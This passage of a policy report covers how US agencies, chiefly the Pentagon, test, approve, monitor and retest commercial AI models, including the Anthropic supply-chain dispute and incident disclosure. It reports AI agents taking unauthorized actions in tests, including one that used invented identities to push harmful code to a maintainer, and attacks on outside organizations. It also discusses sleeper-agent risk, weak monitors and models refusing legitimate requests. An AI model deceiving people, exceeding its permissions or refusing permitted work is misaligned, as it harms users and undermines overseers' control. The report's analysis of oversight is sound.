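No agency had to follow another's conclusion. The GSA decides what goes in its catalog and on USAi, but it does not control Pentagon purchases. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its review discouraged some offices there from using Grok but did not stop the CDAO from signing an agreement. Johnson's staff could send memos to their superiors, who could ignore them. It makes sense to leave the final decision to the buyer, who knows what the model is for, but this also allows a buyer to proceed without publicly explaining why an adverse finding no longer matters.

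It is unclear how the Pentagon weighed the evidence. Officials may have retested Grok and found it improved. They may have accepted the remaining risk because they urgently needed an alternative to Claude, or they may never have considered the GSA's report. The long delay in adding Grok to GenAI.mil would have left time for a retest, but the delay for ChatGPT was almost as long, so this is weak evidence that Grok received extra scrutiny.

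Critics want stricter rules, and a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that agencies are expected to suspend a system when new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately reduce. Deciding what counts as adequate is difficult. If any adverse finding stopped a purchase, every tester could block it, including one who had tested an obsolete version. A more modest rule would require the buyer to record each known finding, say whether it still applies, and attach any new test result. The Pentagon could classify the record and still show it to the relevant committees of Congress.

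Grok is also an unusual example because its owner had close but turbulent relations with the president, and the Pentagon was looking for a replacement for Claude at the time. The public learned about the findings from people inside the government who spoke to reporters, and who may have been more critical of Grok than their colleagues were. A purchase that an agency quietly abandoned after a bad test would be much less likely to make the news, so this case is weak evidence of how often the government overrides its testers.

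Officials did sometimes reject Grok, as the CDAO did under the previous administration. In April 2026, xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. It is unclear whether those requirements concerned safety, quality or something else. Reuters also found that, in the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, only three of the more than 400 with a named supplier involved xAI or Grok. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, and Grok had been on sale through the GSA for only about three months of that year.

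The Energy Department's experience suggests that trial use can begin before testing is complete. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, began a pilot of Grok in June 2025 for answering general questions, summarizing information and creating documents. Grok's pre-deployment testing was still in progress in early 2026, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* (2026). This may be reasonable for a small pilot, which can itself be a kind of test, but it meant staff were using Grok before a final decision on whether they should.

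## Control of safeguards and monitoring after delivery

A test result applies to a system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the developer may replace the model, an administrator may change a filter, and staff will find uses that the testers didn't consider. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon could receive a new model from each supplier several times a year. Someone has to notice these changes, decide which tests to repeat, and have enough access to run them.

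### When to test again

| Event | What to test again | Who would notice the event |
|---|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | Capabilities, safeguards and users' tasks | Developer, host and customer |
| Someone changes a filter or the standing instructions | Safeguards, accuracy and refusals of legitimate requests | Whoever made the change |
| A contractor connects a new tool or database | Security, and what the model can do with the tool | The contractor |
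| Staff use the model for a new task | Accuracy on that task | The staff, and anyone who can read their prompts |
| The service moves to a new host | Security, and any filter that ran on the old host | Both hosts and the customer |
| Someone discovers a new attack or a serious failure | Resistance to that attack or failure | Whoever discovered it |

A replacement model can behave very differently from its predecessor. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The next model could be worse instead of better, and a customer who relied on the old figure would be badly wrong in either case.

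Smaller changes are easier to overlook. Suppose a contractor rewrites the standing instructions of Larch, the hypothetical model, to make it more careful about drug doses. Larch answers 285 of 300 supply questions correctly both before and after the change, but it might have corrected ten mistakes about doses and made ten new ones about storage. A warehouse that asks only about storage would then get worse answers. Testers therefore need to keep the individual answers from each test as well as the score, so that they can compare them.

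The clearest public account of repeat testing comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real applications, and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

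This description is good evidence that the Pentagon has tested how a language model behaves as well as how secure its host is. It comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, then Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not dispute it and relied on it in its own argument. The number of prompts, the pass mark and any rejected models remain unknown. The description covers only new models, so it is unclear whether anyone repeats the tests when a contractor adds a tool or staff take up a new task.

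The published contract terms do not specify who must retest a model. The closest provision, a sentence in OpenAI's agreement for classified use, repeats a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before deployment. The Pentagon would presumably run or order those tests. The provision does not cover a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports, and it does not mention later updates.

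A single retest may also miss weaknesses. After working with CAISI and AISI, Anthropic concluded that repeated rounds of testing help find complex ones. A customer who reruns the same list of questions after each update would catch old faults that return, but not vulnerability to a new attack.

### Who can see a failure and who can correct it

When a developer hosts a model, its staff can usually filter requests, look for suspicious patterns and suspend accounts. They can also change a filter or replace the model without asking the customer to install anything. But they may not detect suspicious use quickly. One company suspended a GAO investigators' account only after the investigators' tests had ended.

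The same control lets a developer withdraw the service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user in response to the government's June 2026 restrictions on the models, which concerned only foreign nationals.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of the opposite arrangement. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything or change the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Government or contractor staff can presumably read the scores, but it is unclear whether anyone does.

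Anthropic cannot change a Claude model that the Pentagon has already deployed. The model is static, so it does not degrade by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to correct a fault, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers then have to test and approve the replacement. In the meantime, the government can disconnect the old model from its tools, restrict who uses it or switch it off.

| Question | Developer hosts and monitors the model | Model runs on an isolated government network |
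|---|---|---|
| Who can detect misuse? | Developer, and the customer from its own records | The government or its contractor, if someone reads the logs |
| Who can detect a wrong answer? | Mainly the user | Mainly the user |
| Who can correct a fault? | Developer, by changing a filter or replacing the model | The government can restrict use; the developer has to supply a new model |
| Who learns of it? | Developer, then the customer if the developer tells it | The government, then the developer if the government tells it |

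An isolated network keeps military prompts away from the developer's staff and prevents the developer from switching off the model during an operation, but it also leaves the government to police its own use. If an office used Claude for something Anthropic had prohibited, only people working for the government or its contractors could notice. The customer had promised to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

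Neither arrangement is good at detecting plausible mistakes. A developer that reads a supply officer's question about medical kits may not know the correct storage limit any better than the officer.

### OpenAI's terms, and what is known of Google's and xAI's

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 combines features of both arrangements. The models run on classified systems, but only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates what it calls a "safety stack", including filters it can update. The company says it will not supply models without safety training or install any models on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer.

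OpenAI says this design lets it check for itself that the Pentagon does not cross any of three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It would therefore have much more control after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If someone discovered a new jailbreak, OpenAI could add a filter within hours.

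A change to a filter could block a legitimate request that worked the day before. The published terms do not require OpenAI to warn the Pentagon of such a change or give it time to test. The Pentagon could ask for each new filter to run at first without blocking anything, recording what it would have blocked, so that testers could look for mistakes before it takes effect.

A filter may also be unable to recognize a prohibited use. An analyst who asks a model to find patterns in a list of phone numbers could be tracking a foreign spy ring or monitoring American protesters, and the prompt might look the same in either case. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and researchers could ask about the purpose, but the company has not said how many there are, which prompts they can read or whether they can stop a use they object to. Its stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, which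 is too drastic for most minor violations.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", with limits that depend partly on the Pentagon's own rules. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says its protections would survive a change of policy because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. A lawyer might dispute that reading, because the published passage gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023) but not for "Department policy" more generally.

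On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a clearer ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Those agencies would need a new agreement, which could have different safeguards.

Google and xAI have also accepted lawful use as the standard, but neither appears to have published comparable terms on filters, cleared staff or monitoring. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. It is unclear whether Google or xAI received them, so outsiders cannot tell who would notice if Gemini or Grok misbehaved on a classified network.

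### Who decides what counts as correct behavior

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The two sides would therefore grade the same test differently. Suppose a tester asks Larch to combine government-purchased location records with social media posts and list every American who attended certain protests. If government lawyers considered the request lawful, the Pentagon would count a refusal as a fault, while compliance could be a fault under Anthropic's policy. Compliance would probably also violate OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, so the correct answer could depend on which company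 had made Larch.

Anthropic's main reason for its limit on weapons was reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January 2026, he said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Testers could examine that claim, for example by measuring how often Claude mistakes an ambulance for a military truck in realistic conditions.

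The limit on surveillance is harder to settle by testing. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which testers could measure. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and this objection would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

Secretary Hegseth held that the military should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His argument is strong on authority, because the public can vote out a government but not a company's executives. It doesn't show that Claude would work reliably in an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published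 a test result that contradicts Amodei.

Anthropic did not give in by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to extend the ban to defense contractors.

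The Pentagon first justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a deliberately "poisoned" new version. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department had not explained why its own pre-deployment tests would miss hidden biases.

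The Pentagon could reasonably have argued that a new version of Claude might contain a sleeper agent, whose hidden behavior testers would probably miss if they did not know what triggered it. But this risk applies to every developer's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining objection.

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

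The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test its models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates. By that measure, OpenAI has at least as much influence over its models, since it also runs their filters, but it has accepted the Pentagon's standard of lawful use.

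The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The agency was presumably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin discussed in her ruling. Its staff had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem.

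Those refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less. The Pentagon could have measured the risk directly by giving Claude Gov 1,000 lawful requests from past operations and counting the refusals. No such result appears to be public.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public as of early December, so the Pentagon can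 still exclude Anthropic under the second law.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained of terms that ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refused to support, which does not rule out other uses.

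The ruling could also affect what developers tell the government. Seventeen former national-security officials warned the appeals court that companies may avoid setting safeguards if a safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer might similarly hesitate to report a failed test that suggested the Pentagon should not use the model for a particular mission.

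### What replacing Claude requires

Claude was the main AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks and was deeply integrated into Palantir's Maven software. Anthropic says the Pentagon's uses of Claude include intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon needed to find another model that could do each of these jobs, then check that the surrounding software still worked with it.

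That second check can reveal faults that a comparison of chatbots would miss. Suppose Larch gives a target's latitude before its longitude, as the mapping tool expects. If the replacement reverses the order, the tool will mark the wrong place even if both models found the right one. Contractors that built products on Claude would need to repeat similar tests. The replacement also needs its own tests for refusals, hidden instructions and invented sources, because Claude's results do not apply to another company's model.

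The Pentagon began formally testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, a few days after Hegseth announced he was dropping Anthropic. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the department wanted to see which models 25 of its "power users" preferred. The tests continued through the spring.

Experienced users are good judges of whether a model fits their work, but 25 people are too few to separate similar products reliably. If two models were equally good and each user chose between them at random, one or the other would still get at least 16 of the 25 votes about 23 percent of the time. The department may have run other tests of accuracy and security, which would be better evidence of whether a replacement was safe to use.

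The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products made it harder to compare them thoroughly with their replacements. That period would have ended at the start of September, although the lawsuits complicated the timetable. It would be safer to run the old and new models side by side on the same work for several weeks, with experts marking where the outputs differed. The transition allowed some time for this, but it is not known whether the Pentagon did it.

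### Telling government customers about incidents

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during tests. In August it learned that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions during AISI's tests. eWeek reports that testers recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

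AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so these results, like those for Astra, may be more relevant to a government version with fewer filters than to the commercial product. The NSA was reportedly trying versions of Mythos on military networks that summer and would have had good reason to ask whether they could behave the same way.

Neither company appears to have published a notice to government customers about these incidents, though private warnings are plausible. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the first release of Mythos and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use it. Anthropic could have warned the agencies through that contact, but the contact does not show that it did.

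A useful notice to the customer would specify which model was involved, which safeguards were on, what the agent could connect to, and whether the government version has the same weights. An official could then decide whether to cut off an agent's internet access or repeat a test without having to guess from news reports.

On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The White House accord that followed in September promised monitoring and outside audits, but the published text does not require companies to tell their government customers about incidents.

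Anthropic also paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. According to eWeek, it withheld its latest Claude model from AISI's pre-release testing. The pause was sensible while the company repaired its controls, but withholding the model deprived customers of an outside check soon after they had learned that such checks were needed.

The government also needs to report faults to the developer. If a soldier on an isolated network finds that a hidden instruction can hijack Larch and no one reports it, the developer cannot fix the fault in the next model, and other agencies may remain exposed. The Pentagon could share a version of the attack without its classified details, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could use without seeing nuclear secrets. In March, OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud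 providers and its own policy and operational staff. That group could circulate these reports, but it is not publicly known to have done so.
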